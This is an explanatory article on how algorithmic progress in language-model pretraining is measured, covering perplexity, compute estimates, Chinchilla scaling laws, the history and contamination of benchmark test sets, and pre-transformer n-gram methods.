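# Algorithmic progress in language model pretraining

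## Perplexity, training compute and what counts as algorithmic progress

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most of what it can do comes from pretraining, the main training phase, in which it learns to predict each next piece of a very large body of text. Pretraining takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or compute. Researchers have found methods that reach the same quality of prediction with less compute, and this saving is called algorithmic progress in pretraining. The best-known estimate of its speed, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

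In that claim, "performance" means how well a model predicts text, and "compute" means the number of operations. Both terms have exact definitions, and the size of the estimate depends heavily on those definitions.

### Loss and perplexity

Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

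To score the model, take a text it did not train on, and at each position look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of each of those probabilities and average them. The result is the loss (also cross-entropy, or log-perplexity), and its unit is the nat. Suppose the text begins "The cat" and continues "sat on the mat", with one token per word:

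| Correct next token | Model's probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| mat | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The four values add up to 5.52, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.38 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 4.0, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. More than half of the total comes from the word "mat". If the model had given that word a probability of 0.10, the loss would have dropped to 1.21 and the perplexity to 3.3. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

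A fixed difference in loss is a fixed ratio in perplexity. Going from 2.5 to 2.4 nats takes perplexity from 12.2 to 11.0, a fall of about 10%. (All of this is per token, so the figures are comparable only between models that cut the text up in the same way; bits per byte, which spreads the loss over the bytes of the text, gets around that.)

Researchers have compared several kinds of model on this score. An n-gram model counts how often each word followed the preceding n − 1 words in its training text and turns the counts into probabilities. A recurrent neural network processes one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its state, which is its only record of the earlier text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops, so information can survive over longer stretches of text. The transformer,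 introduced in 2017, replaces the running state with attention, a mechanism that lets each position draw directly on the earlier tokens in view, and training can process all positions at once.

### Training compute

A neural network consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting. To process one token, a transformer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, or 4N. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

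6ND is a good approximation of training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fuller count for six transformers between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Conventions differ, though. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers), while Hoffmann and colleagues included them, and in small models that table is a large share of the parameters. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent relating loss to compute varied between 0.065 and 0.074 on the same training data, depending only on which operations were counted.

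### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. The one behind most work on algorithmic progress comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training it for a finite time on a finite sample of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

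Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its nickname, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.08 nats, a data penalty of 0.16 and a predicted loss of 1.94. Nearly all of that loss is the part that no method could remove, which leaves about a quarter of a nat for improvement from any source.

With C fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens, so there is a split between them that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. A model with the best split is called "compute-optimal". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 20-to-1 rule only minimises loss for a given training budget, and that developers often train a small model on far more text because small models are cheaper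 to run afterwards.

### Progress as saved compute

One reason to measure progress in compute, rather than by how far the loss has fallen, is that the loss also falls when somebody uses more compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave another reason, which is that equal steps on a performance scale can represent very unequal achievements. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. They therefore held performance constant and measured the compute needed to reach it. By 2019, a network could reach the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations.

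For language models the fixed performance is a loss. Algorithmic progress has happened if a newer method reaches the same loss on the same text with less training compute. Its size is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a recipe for it:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C, split optimally, and record its performance.
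2. Train one the new way, also with compute C, and record its (better) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would have needed to match the new result.
4. The gain is C′/C.

If the old method would have needed twice the compute, the gain is 2. The third step is the difficult one, because usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model, so C′ has to be estimated from a scaling law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison in the other direction, shrinking the new model until it is only as good as the old one. It also treats the gain as a function of compute, so a method can help little in a small model and a lot in a large one. Both directions give the same number if the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, a figure such as "10×" is hard to interpret without the scale at which it holds.

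Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. A run of 10^23 FLOP with methods eight times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed loss to fall by half. Better methods alone double effective compute in the same time. If the gain over t months is g, the halving time in months is t × ln 2 / ln g. A halving time of eight months means a gain of about 2.8 times in one year and 8 times in two years.

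### What the measure leaves out

Cheaper chips do not count as algorithmic progress, because it is measured in operations, not money. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy, in which the bill fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year. By their own count, the operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold. Dollar costs also reflect hardware, cloud prices and how fully engineers use the chips. Some software improvements, such as FlashAttention, which computes attention faster and with less energy, do not count either, because they do not reduce the number of operations.

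The other big exclusion is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on instructions, prompting techniques, access to tools such as a web browser, and reasoning training, which teaches a pretrained model to work through a problem at length before answering. Davidson and colleagues surveyed these enhancements and found that most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly tenfold for the move to reasoning models, at a much higher cost per answer. Epoch AI, the research institute where most of the team behind the eight-month figure worked, also described post-training as a key driver of performance. A halving time for pretraining therefore doesn't show how fast the finished products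 improve.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress does, however, include most of the gains from better training data. If a newer model reaches a given loss from fewer tokens, the cause may be a better learning method or better text, and the statistical model they fitted cannot separate the two.

### Converting loss into compute

For compute-optimal models the Chinchilla formula reduces to a relation between loss and compute alone. Replace D by C/6N, choose the N that makes the loss smallest, and the removable part of the loss, L − E, turns out to be proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published constants that exponent is about −0.154. Solving for C gives the version that Gundlach and colleagues print in an appendix:

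C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

At a loss of 2.5 nats, the bracket is 0.81 and C is about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. At 2.4 nats, the bracket is 0.71 and C is about 5.0 × 10^20 FLOP. Lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.4 nats therefore takes about 2.4 times the compute. If a new method reaches 2.4 nats with the compute the old method needed to reach 2.5, its compute-equivalent gain is 2.4, or 1.24 doublings. That equals about ten months of progress if the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months.

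That is a lot of progress to infer from a 4% change in the loss. If two research groups prepare the test text slightly differently and one scores 0.1 nats lower as a result, the conversion will wrongly count the difference as ten months of algorithmic progress.

Lower down the curve the exchange rate gets steeper, and there it also depends badly on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the printed constants fit them poorly. Rounding was part of the cause. Writing β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set of 10^11 tokens. The rest came from a fitting procedure that had stopped too early, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed. Their refit has E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Putting both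 sets of constants through the same algebra gives:

| Fall in loss (nats) | Compute multiple, published constants | Months at an eight-month halving time | Compute multiple, refitted constants | Months at an eight-month halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.4 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 2.2 to 2.1 | 4.1 | 16 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 2.0 to 1.9 | 13 | 29 | 85 | 51 |

In the first row, the choice of constants makes little difference. In the last row, the same tenth of a nat is worth either two and a half years of progress or more than four, depending on the constants. Most of this gap comes from the irreducible loss, E, because near that floor L − E is small and a change of 0.13 in E is a large part of it. The floor varies with the text and the tokenizer. Gundlach and colleagues list fits from 1.68 to 2.01 in the literature and settled on 1.9 for their own data. With that value, no amount of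 compute would bring a model to 1.9 nats. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, in which loss falls as compute to the power −0.050. On that curve, which is for different text, going from 2.0 to 1.9 takes only 2.8 times as much compute.

Estimating how much compute an old method would have needed at modern scale also requires extrapolation, which can be unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated.

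The conversion also assumes an optimal split between parameters and tokens. By the refitted formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, ten times the usual ratio, uses about 1.6 times the compute that an optimally split model would need for the same loss. A comparison based on total compute alone would place it five or six months behind, even though the methods are identical. Its developers may have just wanted a model that was cheap to run.

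## The test sets: Penn Treebank, One Billion Word and WikiText

A language model's loss depends on the text it is measured on, so a model from 2012 can be compared with one from 2023 only if researchers have scored both on the same text. Few test sets allow this, and the best known are Penn Treebank, One Billion Word, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Ho and colleagues based their eight-month estimate on Penn Treebank and the two WikiText sets, because researchers had used them for long enough to compare old models with new ones.

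Each set has a training text, a smaller validation text for choosing settings, and a test text for the final score.

### What the sets contain

The Penn Treebank is a collection of American English that linguists annotated with grammatical structure in the early 1990s. Language modellers use only its Wall Street Journal articles, without the annotation, in a version that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), Mikolov's team put every word in lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N, deleted punctuation and replaced all but the 10,000 most frequent words with a single unknown-word marker. A typical passage reads "the federal government has had to pump in $ N billion".

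One Billion Word is almost 900 times larger than Penn Treebank. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, wanted a common test at a realistic scale. New techniques take a lot of effort to get working on very large texts, so they chose about a billion words, which most researchers could still handle. Groups with less computing power could train on the first one or ten of its hundred parts. They took English news text from a 2011 machine translation workshop and removed duplicate sentences, which cut it from about 2.9 billion words to 829 million. They then replaced words that appeared fewer than three times with an unknown-word marker and put the sentences in random order.

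Merity and colleagues made the WikiText sets because they thought Penn Treebank was too unlike real language, with no capital letters, no punctuation and hardly any rare words. The larger alternatives either had restrictive licences or, like One Billion Word, had their sentences shuffled. Merity and colleagues took whole Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", removed sections that were mostly lists, and replaced mathematical formulae with a marker. They kept capital letters, punctuation and numbers, although their software split numbers at the comma, so that 8,600 became "8 @,@ 600". WikiText-2 is a small version, about twice the size of Penn Treebank, and WikiText-103 is the full set. Their test sets contain the same 60 articles and differ only in which words are replaced by the unknown-word marker.

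| Test set | Source | Training tokens | Test tokens | Vocabulary | Share of unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Wall Street Journal | 929,590 | 82,431 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| One Billion Word | News text, up to 2011 | about 820 million, with sentence markers | 159,658 | 793,471 | 0.28% |
| WikiText-2 | 600 Wikipedia articles | 2,088,628 | 245,569 | 33,278 | 2.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 28,475 Wikipedia articles | 103,227,021 | 245,569 | 267,735 | 0.4% |

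### What a good score depends on

Penn Treebank's training text is tiny for a neural network. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would suit a model with about 46,000 parameters, but by 2014 researchers were using it to train LSTMs with 66 million. A network of that size can memorize much of its training text, which doesn't help it predict new text. A low perplexity on Penn Treebank therefore depends heavily on regularization, the use of techniques that keep a network from memorizing. One of the most common is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. In the results that Merity and colleagues list, a better form of dropout lowered the perplexity of an LSTM with 66 million parameters from 78.4 to 75.2. That is algorithmic progress on this test set, but it may help very little when a developer has trillions of tokens to train on.

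On One Billion Word, overfitting is less of a problem and extra parameters help more. Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, trained transformers on it with 331 million, 465 million and 1,026 million parameters, and the perplexity fell from 25.22 to 23.91 to 23.02. Their models differed most on rare words, which are numerous in this set. One Billion Word can't measure improvements in the use of long context, because its sentences are in random order and the previous sentence gives no useful clue to the next. Chelba and colleagues warned about this when they released the set.

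WikiText-103 does measure how well a model uses long-range context, because its articles are whole and average about 3,600 tokens. A name that appears in the first paragraph is much easier to predict in the fifth. Baevski and Auli first scored a transformer on blocks of up to 512 tokens, so that words near the start of a block had almost no context, and got a perplexity of 20.51. When they gave the same model 480 tokens of earlier text before each stretch that they scored, the perplexity fell to 19.03 with no further training. Training and testing with blocks of 3,072 tokens brought it down to 18.70. But the length of the articles limits the benefit. When *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* came out, most recurrent networks trained on stretches of 35 words, whereas *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes that many WikiText-103 articles are shorter than the context of the models it tested.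 For a longer-range test, that paper used books averaging 69,000 words.

WikiText-103 is also small enough that regularization matters. Baevski and Auli needed much more dropout on it than on One Billion Word, and their training settings imply roughly 180 passes over its 103 million tokens.

### The rule about training text, and how GPT-2 broke with it

Originally, researchers who reported a score on one of these sets trained only on that set's own training text. Chelba and colleagues explain that this is useful because a language model's performance depends mostly on the amount of training text, how closely that text resembles the test text, and the modelling technique. If everyone trains on the same text, a better score has to come from a better technique or more compute. In terms of the Chinchilla formula, everyone has the same D, the number of distinct training tokens.

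The One Billion Word benchmark did not hold compute constant. Chelba and colleagues' stated aim was the lowest possible perplexity, regardless of model size or training time, so even under the original rule, a new record did not necessarily come from a more efficient method.

In 2019 OpenAI tested its GPT-2 models on the benchmarks without training on them, which researchers call a zero-shot test. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four transformers trained on WebText, a 40-gigabyte collection of about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues chose pages from Reddit links that had at least three net upvotes, and removed all Wikipedia pages. GPT-2's tokenizer works from bytes, so the model can assign a probability to any string. To make the scores comparable with earlier ones, they divided the total log-probability of the test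 text by the benchmark's own word count, rather than by the number of GPT-2 tokens.

| Test set | Earlier record | Smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | Largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 29.41 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.20 | 42.16 |

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models*, lists GPT-2's scores next to the "previous record" for each set, although GPT-2, unlike the earlier models, had not followed the rule about training text.

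GPT-2 improved most on earlier records where the benchmark's own training set was smallest. It cut the record perplexity by more than half on WikiText-2, but by less than 5% on WikiText-103, which has the same test articles and fifty times as much training text. The earlier records were 39.14 on WikiText-2 and 18.3 on WikiText-103, a gap of three quarters of a nat on nearly the same test. Most of that gap must come from the amount of training text, and very little from differences in method.

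On One Billion Word, GPT-2's perplexity was nearly twice the record, and only slightly better than the 43.8 that Chelba and colleagues had reached in 2013 by combining several older kinds of model. Radford and colleagues thought this was probably because the set has by far the most training text, which gave models trained on it a large advantage, and because its preprocessing is among the most destructive, since shuffling the sentences removes all long-range structure. Both explanations are plausible, but Radford and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two effects.

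WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share their test articles, so a model should score about the same on both. But the smallest GPT-2 got a perplexity of 29.41 on WikiText-2 and 37.50 on WikiText-103, a difference of 0.24 nats, which is more than most new methods gain. The largest GPT-2 did better on WikiText-103 instead, so the different vocabularies are unlikely to explain the gap. The team may also have prepared the text slightly differently for the two evaluations.

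### The WikiText-103 record from 2018 on

At the start of 2018, the lowest published perplexity on WikiText-103 in Baevski and Auli's list was 37.2, from a convolutional network, which predicts each word from a fixed window of earlier words. In March, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) set a record with a fast variant of the recurrent network that trained in 12 hours on a single GPU. Baevski and Auli list its perplexity as 33.0. Another team soon lowered the record to 29.2, and in September Baevski and Auli's transformer, with 247 million parameters, reached 18.7.

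That is a fall of 0.45 nats from the previous best, the largest single step in the record from 2018 on. Part of the fall came from more compute. Baevski and Auli trained for 67 hours on eight GPUs, about 45 times as many GPU-hours as the recurrent model took in March, on the same generation of hardware. Part came from the longer context, which by their own measurements lowered perplexity by nearly two points. They also used a new way of representing words, which gives frequent words longer lists of numbers than rare ones. With everything else the same, a conventional representation of the input and output scored 23.38 and theirs scored 20.51. The whole package was much better, but we can't tell from the record how much the transformer design contributed.

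Transformer-XL followed in January 2019 with 18.3. It processes a long text in segments and keeps its internal results from the previous segment, so attention can reach back beyond the current one. GPT-2 scored 17.48 a month later. By June, *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) had reached 17.4 with a modified Transformer-XL trained on the benchmark's own text, just ahead of GPT-2, which has about six times as many parameters. A nearest-neighbour model then reached 15.79. It looks up similar passages in the training text as it makes predictions, and mixes what followed them into its own probabilities.

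The largest drop after that came from scale. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) worked out how to split one transformer across many GPUs, and trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 of them. The model's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 10.81. By the 6ND rule, the training run took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as Baevski and Auli's. Shoeybi and colleagues also departed further from the original rule than OpenAI had, because their 174 gigabytes of training text included Wikipedia, minus the articles in the WikiText-103 test set.

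Shoeybi and colleagues' smaller models help separate the effect of scale from that of training text. Their Megatron model with 355 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.31, while a GPT-2 model of about the same size and design, trained without Wikipedia, had 26.37. Much of that difference of 0.31 nats probably comes from having Wikipedia in the training text, though the training runs differed in other ways. Baevski and Auli's model, trained only on Wikipedia, did slightly better than the Megatron model with about a twelfth of the compute. Because Baevski and Auli trained on exactly the kind of text in the test, comparing only compute and perplexity would wrongly suggest that methods got much worse between 2018 and 2019.

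Models trained only on the benchmark's own training text improved more slowly from then on. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) took a weighted average of seven such models' predictions and reached a perplexity of 13.29, still much worse than Shoeybi and colleagues' score from four years earlier. More than half of the weight went to the nearest-neighbour model from 2019.

### Why the sets lost their role

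The WikiText articles are on Wikipedia, so almost any large collection of web text will contain them unless someone removes them. If a model has trained on the test articles, which is called contamination, its score partly reflects memorization. Both OpenAI and Shoeybi's team filtered their training text to prevent this, but copies get through because other websites reproduce Wikipedia. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) randomly sampled 1,000 twenty-word sequences from WikiText-103's training text and found 12 in WebText, even though OpenAI had removed every Wikipedia page from it.

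Radford and colleagues did a similar check with eight-word sequences from the test texts. For WikiText-103, 2.42% of the sequences appeared in WebText, while 9.09% appeared in WikiText-103's own training text, partly because one of the 60 test articles also appears there and partly because Wikipedia editors reuse paragraphs across related articles. For One Billion Word, the overlap with its own training text was 13.19%. The test sets were therefore not clean even for models that followed the original rule. The effect on scores seems to have been small at that point. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7 when all examples with any overlap were excluded.

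That result is reassuring only for models whose developers filtered their training data. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it left out the Wikipedia-based sets because its training data contained all of their text, and One Billion Word because the data contained a large part of it. Of the four sets, it reported a score only for Penn Treebank. If a developer neither filters nor publishes its training data, outsiders can't tell how much of a low perplexity comes from memorization. Memorization affects recent models more than old ones, so it would make algorithmic progress look faster than it was.

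The age of the text has the opposite effect. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) found that models score worse on One Billion Word the newer their training text is, because the news has changed since 2011. They also found harmful passages in the test set, and argued that researchers should not use news articles to measure language modelling ability at all. Their objection also applies to Penn Treebank, whose articles date from the 1980s, although the effect on its scores has not been measured.

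The benchmarks' old preprocessing also puts new models at a disadvantage. A model trained on the benchmark's own text learns its quirks, such as split numbers, split contractions ("do n't") and the unknown-word marker. A model trained on ordinary web pages has rarely encountered them. The marker occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote "de-tokenizers", small reversible programs that make the benchmark text more like normal writing before the model processes it. These improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. If the gain on WikiText-103 was in that range, GPT-2 would have scored about 20 or worse without them, and would not have beaten Transformer-XL. Shoeybi and colleagues likewise describe their 10.81 as a "properly adjusted" perplexity. Two teams can get different results from identical models if one takes more care over this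 step.

Many developers of large models stopped publishing scores on these sets. They reported accuracy on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks instead, and OpenAI gave GPT-4's loss on a private test set. Ho and colleagues filled some of the gaps by running 25 of the evaluations in their dataset themselves, using a public testing program. They could only do this for models that let outsiders see the probability of each correct token, which are usually models that anyone can download.

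### What researchers use now

One replacement is to hold back part of the training corpus. Radford and colleagues tuned GPT-2 using a 5% sample of WebText that they had kept out of training. Such a sample has no strange markers and no mismatch between training and test text. Shoeybi and colleagues' largest model had a perplexity of 9.27 on its own held-out text, against 10.81 on WikiText-103. Held-out samples work well for comparing models within one project but not across projects, because each project has a different corpus and some corpora are easier to predict than others.

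*Paloma* (2023) is a public collection that tries to solve this. It divides existing datasets into 546 domains, such as individual websites, forums and programming languages, so that researchers can see where a model predicts well. It includes guidelines for fair comparison, but it covers only English and computer code, and the paper says that removing test text from training data still needs more work. The paper also cautions that perplexity is better at showing what a model is learning than what it ought to learn. In some domains, it suggests, differences in score may have more to do with very short or very long contexts than with subject.

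*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) scored all of its models on seven parts of the *Paloma* collection, in bits per byte. Five are samples from large, mostly web-based training corpora, and the other two are Penn Treebank and WikiText-103. The study also reported accuracy on three other tests, including LAMBADA. For new models, these measures are much better than a single perplexity on WikiText-103, but they are hard to apply to models from before the transformer. The published scores for those models are word-level perplexities on the old preprocessed texts, so somebody would have to retrain the LSTMs of 2014 to put them on the new scale.

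## Progress before the transformer: from n-grams to LSTMs

People had been measuring how predictable English is for about sixty years by 2012, when Ho and colleagues' data start. This early work set the baseline that neural networks later had to beat. It also shows how hard it is to tell whether an apparent improvement comes from a better method or from more text, more careful tuning or a weak comparison.

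### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951, before anyone could run a language model on a useful scale, Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* measured how well people could predict text. The subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage from the text before it, choosing from 26 letters and a space, and kept guessing until correct. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times.

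Shannon then replaced each letter with the number of guesses the subject had needed, which turned the passage into a string of mostly 1s. This loses no information, because an identical twin of the subject, making the same guesses, could turn the numbers back into the text. The numbers therefore have the same entropy as the text, where entropy is the average number of bits per character that the best possible code would need. Shannon used the frequencies of the numbers to calculate lower and upper bounds on that entropy, which were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter with 100 letters of context.

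The upper limit holds even if the guesser is imperfect. Shannon proved the lower limit only for an ideal guesser, though he thought that looseness elsewhere in the calculation more than made up for human mistakes. The samples were also small. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney later played the same game with computer models whose entropy was known, and concluded that the entropy of English was probably 1.1 bits or less.

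Shannon's entropy is the same quantity as the irreducible loss E in the Chinchilla formula, measured in bits per character instead of nats per token (one bit is 0.69 nats).

### Speech recognition and the trigram

Language models became useful in speech recognition, where many strings of words can fit the same sounds. Frederick Jelinek described the recogniser as looking for the words that maximise the product of two probabilities: the probability of the sounds given the words, and the probability that a speaker would say those words, which the language model supplies. In 1977, Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM proposed perplexity as a measure of the difficulty of a recognition task.

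Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM later returned to Shannon's question with a computer model in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992). They built a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, using 583 million words of news, parliamentary debates, office correspondence and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, a balanced sample of American prose published in 1961, and got 1.75 bits per character. The trigram model accounted for 1.61 bits, and the rest came from encoding capital letters, spacing and the spelling of unknown words.

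For comparison, the standard Unix compression program needed 4.43 bits per character on the same text. The team admitted that the trigram model seemed "almost moronic" as linguistics, since it ignores grammar and meaning beyond a three-word window. They offered the Brown Corpus as a standard test and hoped others would improve on their result. Because they scored by character, researchers could compare results without first agreeing on a vocabulary.

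Their result also shows that a perplexity means little unless the test set is known. The result is equivalent to about 10.3 bits per word, or a perplexity of over 1,200. An n-gram model trained on less than a million words later scored about 141 on Penn Treebank, which uses lower-case text and a 10,000-word vocabulary.

### Why counting needs smoothing

To predict the word after "party on", a trigram model looks up in its table of counts how often each word followed that phrase and divides by the number of times the phrase occurred. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, used this phrase to explain what goes wrong. Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times, followed by the words below:

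| Next word | Count | Raw probability | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 10 | 0.50 | 0.466 |
| Friday | 6 | 0.30 | 0.266 |
| Monday | 3 | 0.15 | 0.116 |
| Stan | 1 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

"Tuesday" never followed "party on" in the training text, so its raw probability is zero. If a test text contains "party on Tuesday", the loss on "Tuesday" is infinite, and so is the perplexity of the whole text. "Stan" gets 5% because it followed "party on" once.

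Smoothing moves some probability from sequences that occurred to those that did not. The last column subtracts 0.75 from each nonzero count before dividing by 20, which frees 15% of the probability. The model then distributes that 15% according to a simpler prediction based only on the word "on". If the simpler prediction gives each weekday 2%, "Tuesday" gets a probability of 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003, and its loss is 5.8 nats.

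Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney developed in the 1990s, improves the simpler prediction. Suppose "Tuesday" and "Francisco" each occur 1,000 times in the training text. An older method such as Katz smoothing, when it has to fall back on single words, treats them as equally likely after "on". But "Francisco" nearly always follows "San". Kneser and Ney's idea was to count how many different words come before each word, rather than how often it occurs. If "Tuesday" follows 200 different words and "Francisco" only two, "Tuesday" becomes 100 times as likely in a new context. For a model that looks back one word, the formula is:

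P(w | v) = (C(vw) − D) / C(v) + λ(v) × K(w) / K

C(vw) is the number of times w followed v, C(v) is the number of times v occurred, and D is the fixed discount (0.75 above). If w never followed v, the first term is zero. K(w) is the number of different words that precede w, K is the sum of K(w) over the vocabulary, and λ(v) is the total probability subtracted by the discounts from words seen after v.

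In this version, which Goodman calls interpolated, the simpler prediction contributes to every word's probability. In Katz smoothing, it contributes only for words with no count in the longer context. The difference matters most for rare sequences, because a count of one or two is poor evidence. Chen and Goodman (1999) found that Katz smoothing did well on n-grams with large counts, while Kneser-Ney did best on those with small counts.

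### What Goodman gained by combining techniques

By 2001, researchers had published many improvements to the trigram, but had rarely tested them together. Goodman, at Microsoft Research, reimplemented most of them and ran them on the same business news, with training texts from 100,000 to 284 million words. His main ingredients were:

- Kneser-Ney smoothing in place of Katz smoothing
- 5-grams, which look back four words
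- skipping, which ignores a word in the context, so that "show Stan a good time" helps to predict the end of "show John a good time"
- clustering, which groups similar words such as the days of the week
- caching, which raises the probability of words that have already appeared in the document
- sentence mixtures, which use separate models for different types of sentence

All of them together lowered perplexity by 41% on the largest training text, compared with a Katz-smoothed trigram. That is about half a nat. On the smallest text the reduction was 50%, or one bit, which gave the paper its title. (Goodman had first reached 0.91 bits, and added another 5-gram model to get to 1.0061. He admitted that this was of no practical value.)

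The gains were roughly additive, but some depended on each other. Moving from trigrams to 5-grams made predictions worse on small and medium training texts with Katz smoothing, but gave the largest gain of any technique on large texts with Kneser-Ney smoothing. Even longer contexts added little. On the full training text, 6-grams improved on 5-grams by 0.02 bits, and 7-grams added another 0.01.

Goodman estimated that the combined model was roughly 32 times the size of an ordinary trigram model. He could run it only by first looking through the test text and storing just the counts he would need. It reduced a speech recogniser's errors by 8.9%, and he thought more training text alone could probably achieve something comparable. He concluded that trigrams remained standard because no known improvement justified the extra resources it required.

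He also complained that much of the field's progress was an illusion. A typical paper would point out that trigrams miss long-distance connections, propose a more complicated model and show that it beat a trigram. It would rarely compare the new model with a well-smoothed 5-gram or a trigram with a cache, both of which were simple and already available.

### Two trillion words

Google then took the opposite approach, using a cruder method on far more text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that spread the counting over many machines. Its models were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than were used to train Chinchilla fifteen years later, and contained up to 300 billion n-grams.

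Kneser-Ney smoothing required a lot of computation at that scale, so Brants and colleagues introduced a method called Stupid Backoff. As Heafield summarises it, the model drops words from the start of the context until it finds a sequence with a nonzero count. It multiplies the result by a fixed penalty each time it shortens the context. The results don't add up to one, so they are scores rather than true probabilities. Brants and colleagues found that the method approached the quality of Kneser-Ney as the training text grew. With more training text, more of the sequences in a new document have already occurred, so the model shortens the context less often.

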